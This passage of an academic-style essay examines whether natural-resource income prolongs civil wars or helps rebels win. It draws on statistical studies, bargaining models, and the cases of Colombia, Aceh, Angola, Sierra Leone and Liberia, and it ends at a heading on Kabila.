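In Fearon's model, rebels care about both their income during the war and what they stand to gain when it ends. In their 2004 study of how long civil wars last, Collier and colleagues asked which matters more. They compared three explanations of rebellion, one of which is that war results from misjudgement.

| Account | Why rebels fight | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
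| Investment | They expect a reward after victory | Anything that prolongs wars should affect the decision to start one |
| Business | They profit during the war | Wars should continue as long as the rebels can pay for them and survive |
| Mistake | Each side overestimates its chances | Peace should become more likely as both sides learn |

The logic of the test is clearest in a 2001 version of the study, which covers 52 wars. If forests make wars longer by helping rebels hide, but don't make winning more valuable, then rebels who are investing in victory should be reluctant to start a war in a heavily forested country. They would bear the burden of fighting for longer and wait longer for the reward. Rebels who profit from the fighting itself would not have this reason to hold back.

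Wars tended to last longer in countries with more forest cover. Their expected length was about 66% greater at 31% cover, the average for countries with wars of more than four years, than with no forest. But forests had no effect on whether wars started. The variables that Collier and Hoeffler had used to predict the start of wars explained almost nothing about their length, and the best model of length shared only three variables with the model of onset. Collier and colleagues concluded that the expected length of a war matters little to the people who start it.

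The published 2004 version again rejected the investment account and found the evidence consistent with the other two. Collier and Hoeffler later questioned the mistake account too, because the chance of peace seemed to stay fairly constant during a war instead of rising as the fighters learned. But an average across different types of war can hide such a rise, as it did in Fearon's data.

The rejection of the investment account is also open to doubt. It relies on variables having no detectable effect on onset or duration, but a sample of 52 wars can easily be too small to reveal a real effect. In the 2001 version of the results, inequality had no effect on the length of wars, while in the 2004 version high inequality was one of the main factors prolonging them. Rebels might also be investing in victory but badly underestimating how long it will take, in which case the true length of wars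 would not influence their decision.

The best evidence for the business account is that wars tend to be shorter when export prices fall. Cali and Mulabdic's *Trade and Civil Conflict* (2014) similarly found that higher export prices were associated with longer conflicts in developing countries between 1960 and 2010. Falling prices hurt governments too, so these results suggest that the loss of income matters more to rebels, or that both sides have less to fight over. Fearon's model allows for either explanation. In the model, lower wartime income reduces what the rebels must be given, which makes a promise to them easier to keep. The price results therefore support the view that money prolongs wars, but they do not show that rebels fight for profit.

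### The war-profit argument

David Keen took the business account further in *The economic functions of violence in civil wars* (1998), arguing that some people would rather prolong a war than win it. He listed seven sources of gain: pillage, protection money, control of trade, forced labour, access to land, water and minerals, theft of aid, and benefits for the military.

Keen's main evidence is that some armed groups act in ways that make no sense if they are trying to win. They cooperate with the enemy, or attack civilians in ways that create more opponents. Weale writes in *All We Ever Do Is Fight*, a review of Keen's later book *Useful Enemies*, that prolonging the conflict in Sierra Leone in the 1990s suited all sides. Soldiers and rebels who can both loot a diamond area have little reason to fight a decisive battle for it.

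Macartan Humphreys has pointed out that profiting from war does not explain why anyone would refuse a deal that pays more. If a commander earns $5 million a year from a war that costs the country hundreds of millions, the government should be able to offer him $6 million to stop. Humphreys also found no sign that resource wealth makes negotiated endings less likely.

In Fearon's model, a commander may keep fighting because he does not believe that the payments promised in a peace agreement will continue. The money may also go to the wrong people. Rebel leaders can sign an agreement and receive seats in parliament while the officers who run the smuggling routes lose their income. Those officers can prevent peace by continuing to fight.

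Resource income may also increase the number of such people over time. Collier and Hoeffler describe political scientist Jeremy Weinstein's theory that large profits attract recruits who want money and gradually change the character of a rebel group. By the time the group negotiates, many of its members may care little about the cause its leaders are bargaining over.

### Income that a government cannot openly replace

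Illegal goods make it harder for a government to offer rebels more than they earn from war. It can offer them a share of gas revenue or a licence to mine diamonds, but it cannot give them a legal share of the cocaine trade. If it keeps its obligations under drug treaties, it must try to end that income when peace comes and pay any compensation out of other revenue.

Fearon assumes in his model that the two sides' net wartime incomes add up to less than the value of the region at peace. This is reasonable for farmland or a gas field, which war damages, but it may not hold for coca, because prohibition makes cocaine expensive and a remote coca region may produce very little else. If the rebels earn more from coca during the war than the whole region would yield legally, no division of the legal revenue can satisfy them, even if everyone expects the government to keep its word.

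Governments can get around this by tolerating the illegal trade, as Burma's military rulers did, but it is hard to write such an arrangement into a peace agreement. The arrangement can end when a new government takes office or a foreign ally objects, and the former rebels cannot go to court to enforce it. When the trade is illegal, the state therefore has less to offer rebels, and its promises are less reliable.

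### Colombia's 2016 agreement

Colombia shows that drug money does not rule out a negotiated peace. The FARC, which had taxed coca for decades, signed a final agreement with the government in November 2016, weeks after voters narrowly rejected an earlier version. By then the army had killed several of the FARC's top leaders and driven its forces out of much of the country, so the group could no longer expect much from continuing the war, despite its income from coca.

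The agreement did not compensate the FARC for that income. The group promised to leave the drug trade, and the payments went to coca farmers. Families who voluntarily pulled up their coca plants were to receive a monthly allowance for a year, help with growing food, and support for a longer-term farming project. The state could still destroy crops by force where farmers refused to take part.

The peace agreement gave FARC members benefits that the government could legally provide. Courts could grant amnesty for drug trafficking if it had funded the rebellion and not enriched those involved. The FARC's successor party received ten guaranteed seats in Congress for two terms. To make the promises harder to break, the two sides invited a United Nations mission to monitor them, and Congress amended the constitution in 2017 to require later governments to carry out the agreement in good faith.

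Those safeguards faced a test in 2018, when Iván Duque, whose party had opposed the agreement, became president. He did not cancel it, but his government stopped enrolling new families in the crop programme and relied more on forced eradication. About 99,000 families had already joined, and many waited years for the farming projects. Armed groups also killed more than 400 former FARC members after the signing. The government honoured enough of the agreement to keep most former fighters at peace, but those who had feared disarming had good reason.

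Two groups of FARC members kept fighting or returned to war. Most of the First Front, a unit in the coca-growing south-east, refused to join the peace process in 2016. It refused before the final signing, so broken promises cannot have been the cause, and its access to drug routes gave it a way to pay for further fighting. This fits the business account well. Iván Márquez, the FARC's chief negotiator, signed the agreement but announced in August 2019 that he was returning to war because the state had betrayed it. Jesús Santrich, another negotiator, joined him. Márquez's stated reason fits Fearon's account, but the United States wanted to try Santrich for cocaine trafficking, which makes it hard to know how far to believe Márquez.

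The agreement took the FARC's large army out of the war but left income from the drug trade available to other groups. Breakaway FARC factions, the ELN and criminal groups moved into areas the FARC had left. United Nations estimates show coca cultivation growing from about 146,000 hectares in 2016 to 253,000 in 2023. In January 2025, the ELN attacked a FARC splinter group in Catatumbo, a coca region on the Venezuelan border, and the fighting drove more than 50,000 people from their homes.

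Some of the political guarantees have since expired. The second term of reserved seats ended in July 2026, ten years after the main negotiations, while the constitutional duty to carry out the agreement runs until August 2030. The former fighters have disarmed, so they are much less able to punish a breach than they were in 2016.

### When resource revenue pays for peace

Resources can also make peace easier by giving the government something to offer. One example is Aceh, a gas-producing province of Indonesia where the separatist Free Aceh Movement had fought since 1976. In an agreement signed in Helsinki in August 2005, the movement gave up its demand for independence and the government promised Aceh 70% of the revenue from its oil, gas and other natural resources. The rebels handed in their weapons by the end of the year, a former rebel won the 2006 election for governor, and the war did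 not resume.

A 2001 law that offered Aceh about 70% of its oil and gas revenue for eight years did not end the war. Many Acehnese had little faith in the offer because earlier governments had promised the province autonomy and then failed to respect it. The 2005 agreement added European and South-East Asian monitors and allowed former rebels to compete for office through local parties. It also followed a military offensive that had weakened the rebels, as well as the tsunami of December 2004. With so many changes, nobody can say how much the revenue contributed to peace, but the failure of a similar share in 2001 suggests that the offer's credibility mattered at least as much as its size.

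Aceh's gas was also running out by 2005, so the government had less to gain by breaking its promise. Fearon argues that a more valuable region generally makes deals harder because the government gains more by taking it back. His argument assumes that war costs both sides more than it brings in. When rebels make a net profit, whether a deal can last depends on the size of that profit relative to the region's value at peace. In the numerical example, no lasting deal could satisfy rebels who earned 0.5 from a region worth 1. If peace allowed companies to reopen mines and doubled the region's value, the same income would be a quarter of that value, which is below the limit of 0.34, and a deal could hold.

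Gas fields and deep mines are better suited to paying for peace than river-bed diamonds or coca, because they need investment that war keeps away and the state can divide their revenue openly. Although river-bed diamonds are legal, rebels can dig them almost as easily during a war as in peacetime. Sierra Leone's peace agreement of July 1999 made the rebel leader Foday Sankoh chairman of a commission in charge of the country's minerals. His forces kept control of the main diamond fields, and in May 2000 they took about 500 United Nations peacekeepers hostage.

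## Whether resource income helps rebels win

Rebels who defeat the government do not have to trust it to keep a peace agreement. Money from diamonds or coca pays for rifles and fighters and probably helps rebels survive, but whether it also helps them win is harder to establish. Many rebel groups survive for decades without coming close to power. Day (2019), in *The Fates of African Rebels*, quotes Yoweri Museveni, whose guerrillas captured Uganda's capital in 1986, as calling an insurgent's survival a success in itself.

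### The power to resist and the power to target

*It Takes Two* (Cunningham, Gleditsch and Salehyan 2009) distinguishes two kinds of rebel strength. The power to target is a group's ability to hurt or defeat the state, for example by winning battles against its army. The power to resist is its ability to avoid destruction, for example by holding remote territory or hiding among civilians. A group can have one without the other. The FARC never captured a significant city, but Colombia's army could not drive it out of the countryside.

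A government has good reason to make concessions to rebels with the power to target, because it might lose the war, or rivals in the capital might use its defeats to unseat it. It has much less reason to concede to rebels who can only resist, and a concession might encourage other groups to take up arms. But it cannot easily destroy these rebels, because finding a small clandestine group takes careful policing rather than battles. The rebels won't disarm without guarantees of their safety, so the war drags on.

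To test this argument, Cunningham and colleagues collected data on 404 pairs of one government and one rebel group that had fought each other since 1945. Most earlier studies had grouped all of a country's rebels together and measured only the state, which hides cases like the southern Philippines, where one Moro rebel group signed an autonomy agreement in 1996 while two others fought on. Coders judged how strong each group was relative to the government and whether it had at least moderate control of some territory.

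The results on duration fit the argument well. Wars against rebels stronger than the government were about three times as likely to end in a given period as wars against weaker rebels. Where rebels controlled territory, wars were about 38% less likely to end. The largest effect was for rebels with a high capacity to obtain arms, whose wars were more than six times as likely to end. Coders gave that rating in only 1.5% of observations, so the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval about 1.7 to 26). Control of territory was almost uncorrelated with the capacity to obtain arms or to fight, which supports treating the power to resist as a separate kind of strength.

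Cunningham and colleagues then examined how the wars ended, leaving out coups and colonial wars. Of the 288 endings, 46 were rebel victories, 62 were government victories and 69 were formal agreements. The other 111 were mostly wars that faded into low activity. The table shows how each kind of strength changed the odds of a particular ending, relative to the odds that the war would continue. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled.

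| Position of the rebels | Rebel victory | Agreement | Government victory | Low activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger than the government | 10.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| As strong as the government | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| In control of territory | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Rebels who match or outmatch the army win far more often. Controlling territory shows no such benefit, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a two-thirds reduction in the odds of rebel victory to an increase of about two-thirds. Another estimate suggests that wars against rebels with territory fade out less often, contrary to what Cunningham and colleagues had expected.

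The link between rebel strength and victory may be partly circular. Coders rated a group's fighting capacity by its ability to win major battles, and a group that later won the war probably looks stronger in later accounts than it did at the time. This is less of a problem for territorial control, which is easier to observe before a war ends.

The odds of victory also fell more for governments than for rebels as wars went on. After ten years of war, the odds of a government victory were about 35% of what they had been after one year, while the odds of a rebel victory were about 49% of their earlier level. Resource income might therefore improve a rebel group's prospects relative to the government's if it gets the group through the first few years, when armies destroy many rebel groups. But the pattern could also arise because armies destroy the weakest groups first and leave the ones that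 were always hard to beat. In that case, keeping a weak group alive for longer would not make it a stronger opponent.

### What extra strength buys

Economists use a formula called a contest success function to convert the strengths of two sides into their chances of winning. In a common version, the rebels' chance is

P = R^m / (R^m + G^m).

Here R is the strength of the rebels and G is the strength of the government. The exponent m sets how decisive an advantage in strength is. If m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. If m is 2, the stronger side's chance of winning is greater than its share. The table shows the rebels' chances against a government with a strength of 100.

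| Rebel strength | Chance of winning if m = 1 | Chance of winning if m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.25% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1% |
| 50 | 33% | 20% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 67% | 80% |

Suppose diamond income lets a small rebel group double its strength from 5 to 10. Its chance of winning rises by about four percentage points if m is 1, but by less than one point if m is 2. A group that doubles its strength from 50 to 100 gains 17 points if m is 1 and 30 points if m is 2. Extra money therefore raises the chance of winning most for rebels who are already close to matching the army. Few rebels are that strong, and in the data of Cunningham and colleagues, they were at least as strong as the government in only about 11% of observations.

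In the formula, strength is the same everywhere, but armies are usually weaker far from home. The economist Kenneth Boulding named this the loss-of-strength gradient in 1962, and scholars have used it to explain how far a state's military power reaches. *Dude, Where's My Conflict?* (Buhaug 2010) uses it to study where civil wars occur. Gates and Lujala (2005) built distance into a contest success function in *Geography, Strategic Ambition, and the Duration of Civil Conflict*, and Buhaug joined them for the published study, *Geography, Rebel Capability, and the Duration of Civil Conflict*.

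A simplified example shows why distance matters. Suppose the rebels' base is 600 km from the capital and each side's strength halves with every 200 km from its own base. Government forces that leave the capital with a strength of 100 reach the rebels' base with 12.5. Rebels who march on the capital lose the same proportion of their strength.

| Rebel strength at their own base | Chance of winning a battle there | Chance of winning a battle at the capital |
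|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 0.02% |
| 20 | 72% | 0.06% |
| 40 | 91% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 98% | 1.5% |

If resource income doubles the group's strength from 10 to 20, its power to resist grows a great deal, and the rebels go from probably losing their base to probably keeping it. Their power to target barely grows, and they still have almost no chance of taking the capital. They would need a strength of 800, eight times the government's, to have an even chance.

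What counts as winning depends on the rebels' aims. Separatists mainly need to hold their own region until the government gives up, while rebels who want to govern the country have to oust the current government. Not all of the latter attack the capital. Those who do often take an indirect route, according to Reeder and Uzonyi's *Hit where it hurts*.

Buhaug, Gates and Lujala tested their model on precisely dated conflicts, using geographic data on where the fighting occurred. Conflicts lasted substantially longer far from the government's main stronghold, along remote international borders and in regions with valuable minerals. Conflicts with militarily capable rebels ended sooner. These results agree with the example, because remote rebels are hard to destroy and badly placed to win, while capable ones can force a result. But the researchers tested only how long conflicts lasted, and a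 short war may end in either side's defeat. They infer from the model that geography also affects who wins.

### How resource-funded wars end

Conrad and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how conflicts end, because they had yearly data on which groups earned money from resources. They found that resource income had no significant relationship with the chance that a conflict would end in a peace agreement or in total victory for one side. It did make conflicts significantly less likely to end by fading into low activity, especially when the income came from smuggling.

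That result fits their theory that smuggling gives rebels the power to resist but not to target. Elsewhere in the article they go further and write that groups funded by smuggling are no more likely to win. The test they describe does not quite support this, because it does not distinguish rebel victories from government victories.

In a 2005 study, Macartan Humphreys linked oil production to the onset of war, but he also found that wars in countries producing more oil and diamonds were shorter and more often ended in military victory. He did not establish which side won, so the finding cannot show that resources help rebels win.

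The two studies probably differ mainly because national output does not show which side gets the money. Suppose a state earns most of its revenue from offshore oil, while rebels in the interior have no resources. The government might win such a war quickly. Humphreys's data would count it as a resource-rich war, while the data of Conrad and colleagues would count it as one without rebel resource income.

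Buhaug and Lujala (2005), in *Accounting for Scale*, criticise this use of national figures because most civil wars affect only a small part of a country. Lujala (2009), in *Deadly Combat over Natural Resources*, shows how misleading such figures can be. Oil and gas production inside the conflict zone was associated with deadlier fighting, and production outside it with less deadly fighting, but no resource measure had any effect at the national level.

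The choice of resources may also contribute. Humphreys studied oil and diamonds, while Conrad and colleagues also counted many others, including drugs, timber, cocoa and coffee. A government may fight harder to recover an oilfield than a poppy field, because it can openly sell the oil. Humphreys also suggested that outside powers have an interest in ending wars that threaten their supply of raw materials, though they have no such interest in restoring the supply of opium.

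The studies also cover different periods. In Conrad and colleagues' data, which begin in 1990, some groups turned to resources because the loss of foreign sponsors had already weakened them. Comparing these groups with others could then make resource income look less useful than it was.

### What the missing link with victory can show

The lack of a significant link between resource income and victory is weak evidence that the money does not help rebels win. One reason is that opposite effects on the two sides would cancel out in a test that combined rebel and government victories. Suppose that in wars without resource income, the rebels have a 4% chance of winning each year and the government has an 8% chance. If the income reversed those figures, it would double the rebels' chances, but the yearly chance that either side wins would remain 12%.

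Another problem is that a study counting rebel victories separately would have few to analyze. Rebels win only some of the civil wars that end in victory for either side, and the share of wars that end this way depends on which wars are counted. Fearon and Laitin cite an often-quoted estimate of two-thirds, but Kreutz's broader count, which includes much smaller conflicts, put the share at about 35%.

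Conrad and colleagues' sample includes 162 endings and covers 277 years of conflict with resource income and 309 without. If 20 of those endings were rebel victories and resource income doubled a group's chance of winning in any given year, about 13 of the victories would fall in years with income, on average, compared with nine or ten if the income made no difference. A simple test at the usual 5% level would require at least 15, so it would detect the doubling only about 22% of the time.

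These studies also estimate the chance of each type of ending in a given year, which differs from the share of wars that eventually end that way. The next example uses invented figures that roughly match the pattern Conrad and colleagues found. In it, resource income leaves the yearly chances of victory and agreement unchanged but makes a war less likely to fade out.

| Ending | Yearly chance without income | Eventual share without income | Yearly chance with income | Eventual share with income |
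|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel victory | 2% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Government victory | 6% | 15% | 6% | 24% |
| Peace agreement | 4% | 10% | 4% | 16% |
| Fading out | 28% | 70% | 13% | 52% |

The rebels eventually win 8% of the wars with resource income and 5% of those without it, because rebels with income stay in the war longer and have more chances to win. The money does not improve their chances in any single year. The share of wars that the government wins rises in the same proportion, so the money does not change which side is more likely to win. The real gain for rebels would probably be smaller, because their yearly chance of victory tends to fall as a war goes on.

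If a study found that rebel groups with more resource income win more often, the reason could be that winning raises income. A group that is winning captures more mines, and investors are more willing to buy booty futures from it, which are rights to resources it has yet to capture. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to look at changes in income that the fighting did not cause, such as those from a fall in world prices, and then record which side won.

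### Guerrilla wars and conventional wars

How rebels fight is closely related to how their wars end. Balcells and Kalyvas (2014), in *Does Warfare Matter?*, divide civil wars into three types. In conventional wars, both sides have heavy weapons and fight pitched battles along clear front lines, as in Libya in 2011. In irregular wars, lightly armed guerrillas avoid direct battles with a much stronger army. In what they call symmetric non-conventional wars, both sides are lightly armed, often because the state has collapsed. Liberia's civil war is one of their examples.

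The table gives approximate results from the working-paper version, Balcells and Kalyvas (2012), which covers 147 wars between 1944 and 2004. A draw means the government had to grant some of the rebels' demands in a settlement. The lengths are averages for wars that had ended.

| Type of war | Average length | Government wins | Draw | Rebels win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 40 months | 43% | 27% | 30% |
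| Irregular | 113 months | 64% | 15% | 20% |
| Symmetric non-conventional | 49 months | 20% | 55% | 25% |

Irregular wars last almost three times as long as conventional ones, but rebels win fewer of them. Balcells and Kalyvas conclude that guerrilla warfare makes a rebellion easier to start and keep going without making victory more likely. They argue that guerrilla warfare's reputation as the ideal weapon of the weak comes from a few famous cases, such as China, Cuba and Vietnam.

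The evidence on how long wars last is stronger than the evidence on who wins. The difference in rebel victories between conventional and irregular wars was no longer statistically significant once the study accounted for the end of the Cold War. The study also counts wars that end without political concessions to the rebels as government wins. It may therefore include some wars that the Uppsala data would classify as fading out, which would make irregular warfare look less successful for rebels.

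They also did not measure how rebels paid for their wars. But their findings suggest that resource income would make victory more likely only if it let guerrillas build an army that can fight a conventional war. Rebel groups in conventional wars are much larger on average than those in either of the other types, and they need artillery, vehicles, fuel and trained crews. A group that earns enough to maintain 2,000 guerrillas may be very far from able to afford such an army.

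Rebels can sometimes win without such an army. The Taliban were fighting an irregular war when the study appeared, and they took Kabul in 2021 as foreign troops left. In the contest success function, a group can win because the government's strength falls, even if its own does not rise. Income that only keeps the group alive can therefore help it win, because it lets the group wait for the government to lose a foreign ally or split. Museveni's view of survival makes sense for a group in this position.

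### Why more money may not mean more victories

Resource sites can force rebels into battles that favor the army. A group that depends on a mine has to defend it or lose the income, usually against an army with heavier weapons. Lujala's findings fit this explanation. Conflicts were deadlier where the conflict zone contained gem mines or oil and gas production, and deadliest where separatists fought in oil- or gas-producing regions. They were less deadly where farmers grew drug crops. Poppy and coca fields are spread out and easier to replace, so rebels have less reason to defend any one of them.

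According to *Natural resource wars in the shadow of the future*, sides that expect a long war avoid fighting in resource-rich areas. A government that hopes to recover a mine intact, for example, has reason not to shell it. If both sides hold back, the rebels keep their income, but neither side gets closer to winning.

Rebels may also spend the money on survival. Conrad and colleagues describe groups that bribe their way across borders, pay local leaders for support and set up havens in neighbouring countries. Armed groups in the Sahel have paid recruits much more than local legal jobs do and supplied residents with fuel, food and cigarettes. This spending makes a group harder to destroy, but it does not buy the weapons the group would need to take a city.

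Some of the skills that help rebels survive prepare them poorly for conventional war. Smugglers do best in small, scattered units that can move quickly and unnoticed. To capture and hold a capital, a group has to gather thousands of fighters and supply them in the open, where aircraft and artillery can hit them. Commanders who control profitable smuggling routes may be reluctant to make that change, especially if they would have to give up their income to a central army.

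Governments may find it convenient to leave rebels alone when they earn their money from resources in a remote province. Low-level violence there does not threaten the capital, and a campaign to end it could cost more than the violence does. The rebels can keep earning money for years without having to become stronger, but they may be unable to make the government negotiate.

### Recruits who come for the pay

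Jeremy Weinstein argues in *Inside Rebellion* (2007) that money can also make a rebel army worse by attracting less committed recruits. He divides potential recruits into consumers, who want to be paid now, and investors, who will accept years of hardship for a cause or for rewards after victory. Leaders prefer investors but cannot identify them by asking, because every recruit has a reason to claim commitment.

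A poor group deters consumers without trying, because it can offer only promises. Those who join either believe in the cause or trust the leaders because of shared ethnic, religious or political ties. A rich group can offer pay or loot from the start, which attracts many consumers, and leaders who need fighters quickly have little incentive to spend years building trust with investors.

Consumers join for immediate rewards, so when the fighting becomes dangerous and the rewards stop, they are more likely to desert or rob civilians. Robbery gives civilians a reason to inform on the group to the army. This is a serious problem in an irregular war, where rebels depend on civilians to keep their location secret. A group with more fighters could therefore be less able to fight the state than a smaller one whose members stay and follow orders.

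Weinstein supports the argument by comparing rebel groups in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru. The Peruvian case is useful because the comparison is between parts of the same movement. Shining Path's units in the coca-growing Upper Huallaga Valley had much more money than its other units and were less disciplined. But this evidence mostly concerns how rebels treat civilians. It shows one way money might prevent victory but doesn't establish how often this happens.

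Leaders can also limit the damage. The FARC earned large sums from coca but did not pay its fighters regular wages, which made it less attractive to people who only wanted money. The problem may also depend on the type of war. Balcells and Kalyvas expect guerrilla groups to rely on volunteers, conventional rebel armies to draft soldiers, and militias in collapsed states to abduct or pay recruits. If they are right, a rebel army strong enough to draft its soldiers can spend its resource income on weapons, and it matters less whether those soldiers are investors.

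### When the money could be enough to win

Rebels who use their income to get heavy weapons are much more likely to force an end to the war. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, access to arms was more strongly associated with shorter wars than any other measure except whether the conflict was a coup. Their best example is the Afghan mujahideen, whose fortunes improved dramatically when the United States and Pakistan supplied more weapons. Governments can provide anti-aircraft missiles and the training to use them, whereas a group with diamonds has to find a dealer who will sell such weapons and a route to deliver them.

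Resources do not help rebels who cannot sell them. The Bougainville Revolutionary Army in Papua New Guinea operated on an island with one of the world's largest copper mines, but it forced the mine to close at the start of the war and had to use weapons left over from the Second World War.

Prins and colleagues found that piracy shortened conflicts when weaker groups used it, which is harder to reconcile with the view that extra income only prolongs wars. If stolen cargo and ransoms increased those groups' power to target government forces, we would expect shorter wars. But piracy may also have shortened wars by provoking a stronger response from the government or foreign navies, and we can't tell which happened from the length of the war.

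The strength of the state probably matters most. In the earlier example, with m at 2, rebels who doubled their strength from 5 to 10 gained almost nothing against a government with a strength of 100. Against a government with a strength of 10, the same increase raises their chance of winning from 20% to 50%. The distance to the capital also matters less if no organised force defends it. An income that would only sustain a guerrilla group in Colombia could therefore be enough for rebels to take power in a country whose soldiers have gone unpaid for months.

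## Rebels who took power with resource money and rebels who were defeated

Statistical studies seldom record which side won a war, so much of what is known about loot and victory comes from histories of particular wars. The best-known comparison of such histories, Michael Ross's *How Do Natural Resources Influence Civil War?* (2004), covers thirteen wars fought in the 1990s: two in Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of Congo) and one each in Afghanistan, Angola, Burma, Cambodia, Colombia, Congo-Brazzaville, Indonesia (Aceh), Liberia, Peru, Sierra Leone and Sudan.

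Ross chose these wars because others had already linked them to natural resources. They are useful for ruling out explanations, because a mechanism that does not appear where it was most likely to operate probably does not operate often. But they cannot show how common a mechanism is in civil wars generally, because the sample leaves out wars without resource money.

He tested seven hypotheses. Three were about how resources might start a war: future rebels could loot them to raise money for a rebellion, extraction could anger local people, or a rich region could try to secede. Two were about how long wars last. Resource income could keep the weaker side fighting, and it could change what the fighters stood to gain from peace. The other two were about casualties, which might rise if armies fought over mines, or fall if they cooperated to plunder them.

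Ross rejected the first two hypotheses, although they were among the most widely cited. He found no war that rebels had started with money from resources they had already looted. Resources had a clearer effect on how long wars lasted, lengthening them more often than shortening them.

He argued that resource money can lengthen or shorten a war, depending on which side gets it. If it goes to the weaker side, that side can avoid defeat and the war drags on. If it goes to the stronger side, the war may end sooner. This would explain why resource money was present in both Angola's 27-year war and a four-month war in Congo-Brazzaville.

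The argument is plausible but hard to test, because historians often judge which side was weaker after they know who won. The balance of strength can also change quickly. Charles Taylor's rebels numbered about a hundred when they entered Liberia in December 1989, and they held most of the country six months later. Prins and colleagues also found that piracy shortened wars when weaker groups used it, which is evidence against the argument.

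### Two rebel groups that lost

UNITA was defeated even though it earned more from diamonds than most rebel groups earn from any source. It began fighting Angola's government in 1975 with help from South Africa and later the United States, while Cuban troops defended the government. The foreign armies had left by 1991. UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, lost the first round of a presidential election in September 1992 and went back to war, now relying mainly on diamonds from river gravels in the north-east. Global Witness estimated in 1998 that UNITA had made $3.7 billion from diamonds since 1992, more than $500 million a year.

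Resource money gave UNITA some ability to attack the state as well as resist it. A UN panel reported in 2000 that the group had bought heavy weapons in eastern Europe and brought them in through Togo and Burkina Faso. By the end of 1998, UNITA was defending towns in the central highlands with tanks and artillery, as guerrillas must be able to do to win a conventional war.

But the government had much more money. Angola exported about $3 billion worth of oil in 1998, when the price was very low, and about $7 billion worth in 2000, according to International Monetary Fund figures. The companies kept part of that, but in 1999 they also paid the government close to $900 million for the right to explore three deep-water blocks. Most of the oil came from offshore wells, which UNITA could not capture or easily attack.

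The army took UNITA's main strongholds, Bailundo and Andulo, in October 1999. UNITA could still afford guerrilla warfare and returned to it, but soldiers killed Savimbi in February 2002 and his successors signed a ceasefire six weeks later. International sanctions and the loss of friendly governments in neighboring countries had also weakened the group, so the government's oil revenue cannot fully explain its defeat. Still, UNITA's diamond income was large for a rebel group but less than the government earned from oil, and the case shows why a rebel group's income is a poor guide to its chances unless one also knows what the state earns.

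The rebels also lost in Sierra Leone, although the state there was not rich. The Revolutionary United Front (RUF) entered from Liberia in March 1991 with Charles Taylor's help. Little was known about its diamond income. A UN panel reported in December 2000 that estimates ranged from $25 million to $125 million a year.

By early 1995, the RUF was close to the capital, Freetown, and the army was collapsing. The government hired Executive Outcomes, a South African military company, which used only a few hundred men to drive the rebels away from the city and out of the main diamond district within months. An associated firm obtained a diamond concession, so Sierra Leone's minerals helped pay for both the rebellion and the government's defence.

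In May 1997, after Executive Outcomes had left, soldiers overthrew the elected government, and the RUF entered Freetown at their invitation. Nigerian-led troops drove out both the soldiers and the rebels nine months later. The rebels attacked the city again in January 1999 but failed to hold it. In 2000, after the RUF had taken UN peacekeepers hostage, Britain sent troops, and Guinea's army attacked the rebels from across the border. The rebels disarmed by January 2002. In the election that May, their party won less than 2% of the presidential vote and no seats in parliament.

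Sierra Leone had almost all the conditions that might be expected to produce a rebel victory: diamonds that anyone could dig, a neighbour supplying weapons and a state that could barely pay its soldiers. The rebels kept losing because outsiders fought in the army's place. Rebels in a collapsing state therefore have to reckon with outside intervention as well as the state's own forces.

### Charles Taylor's timber and iron

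Taylor faced a similar foreign force in Liberia and still became president. *Feeding Civil War* (Lidow 2008) describes how Taylor's National Patriotic Front of Liberia (NPFL) grew from about a hundred fighters trained in Libya. Government soldiers in many towns fled without a fight. The leaders of Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire also supported Taylor.

By May 1990, the NPFL held the port of Buchanan, and foreign companies had resumed large-scale exports of timber and iron ore. By the end of the year, Taylor was earning an estimated $100 million a year in taxes from these companies, according to Lidow, who cites the historian Stephen Ellis and the political scientist William Reno. In 1996, William Twaddell, a senior American diplomat, gave the US Congress a lower estimate of about $75 million a year.

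Taylor's men had reached the suburbs of the capital, Monrovia, by June 1990, when the exports had only just resumed, so resource income cannot explain how he overran most of the country. Libyan training, help from two West African governments and an army that would not fight explain it much better.

The income can help to explain how Taylor stayed in the war for the next seven years despite his setbacks, since it let him keep buying weapons and paying his commanders. A West African force led by Nigeria landed in August 1990 to keep him out of Monrovia, and rival militias later took some of his territory. His large offensives against the capital in 1992 and 1996 both failed.

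Lidow argues that the way the money reached Taylor also mattered. Foreign companies paid into bank accounts that Taylor controlled, so his commanders depended on him. Lidow calls this top-down income, in contrast to bottom-up income, such as loot and hand-dug diamonds, which local commanders collect themselves. A leader who relies on bottom-up income has to take money from subordinates who would rather keep it.

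A simple version of the model shows what a salary can do. Suppose a commander holds a district with goods worth $100,000. He can loot 40% of them now, or tax them at 10% and receive a salary of S from the leader, who stops paying looters. If he expects to be moved soon, he will behave well only if

$10,000 + S > $40,000,

so the salary has to be more than $30,000. If the leader notices only half of all looting, a looter still has an even chance of being paid. The condition becomes

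$10,000 + S > $40,000 + 0.5S,

and the salary has to exceed $60,000. A commander who expects to stay for years needs less, because looting leaves him with less to tax later.

This fits what people told Lidow when he visited 22 places in Liberia in 2007. They said that markets worked in many of the towns Taylor's men held, and that commanders punished soldiers who stole there. On remote roads, where nobody was watching, soldiers robbed traders. But the interviews took place more than ten years after most of these events, and Lidow was trying to explain markets rather than military success. Taylor's forces also massacred thousands of civilians, so commanders who limited looting did not necessarily restrain their soldiers in other ways.

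Liberia's war is the best example among these wars of a rebel leader winning office partly because he could keep fighting. It ended with an election in July 1997, which Taylor won with about 75% of the vote. He had more money than the other candidates and owned a radio station that reached most of the country. Many Liberians also believed that he would start the war again if he lost. His years of timber and iron revenue had not enabled him to capture Monrovia, but they had sustained his army long enough to make that threat believable.

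Taylor had been one of the richest rebels in Africa, but resource money was not enough to keep him in power. A new rebel group, Liberians United for Reconciliation and Democracy (LURD), reached Monrovia in 2003 and helped to force him to resign as president that August. LURD managed resources worse than Taylor's rebels had. It received weapons from Guinea but apparently no money, and Lidow found that its leaders could not organise diamond mining or sell rubber from the plantations they held. When its fighters captured Monrovia's port, they looted it for themselves and the leadership got very little.

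### Kabila and the contracts

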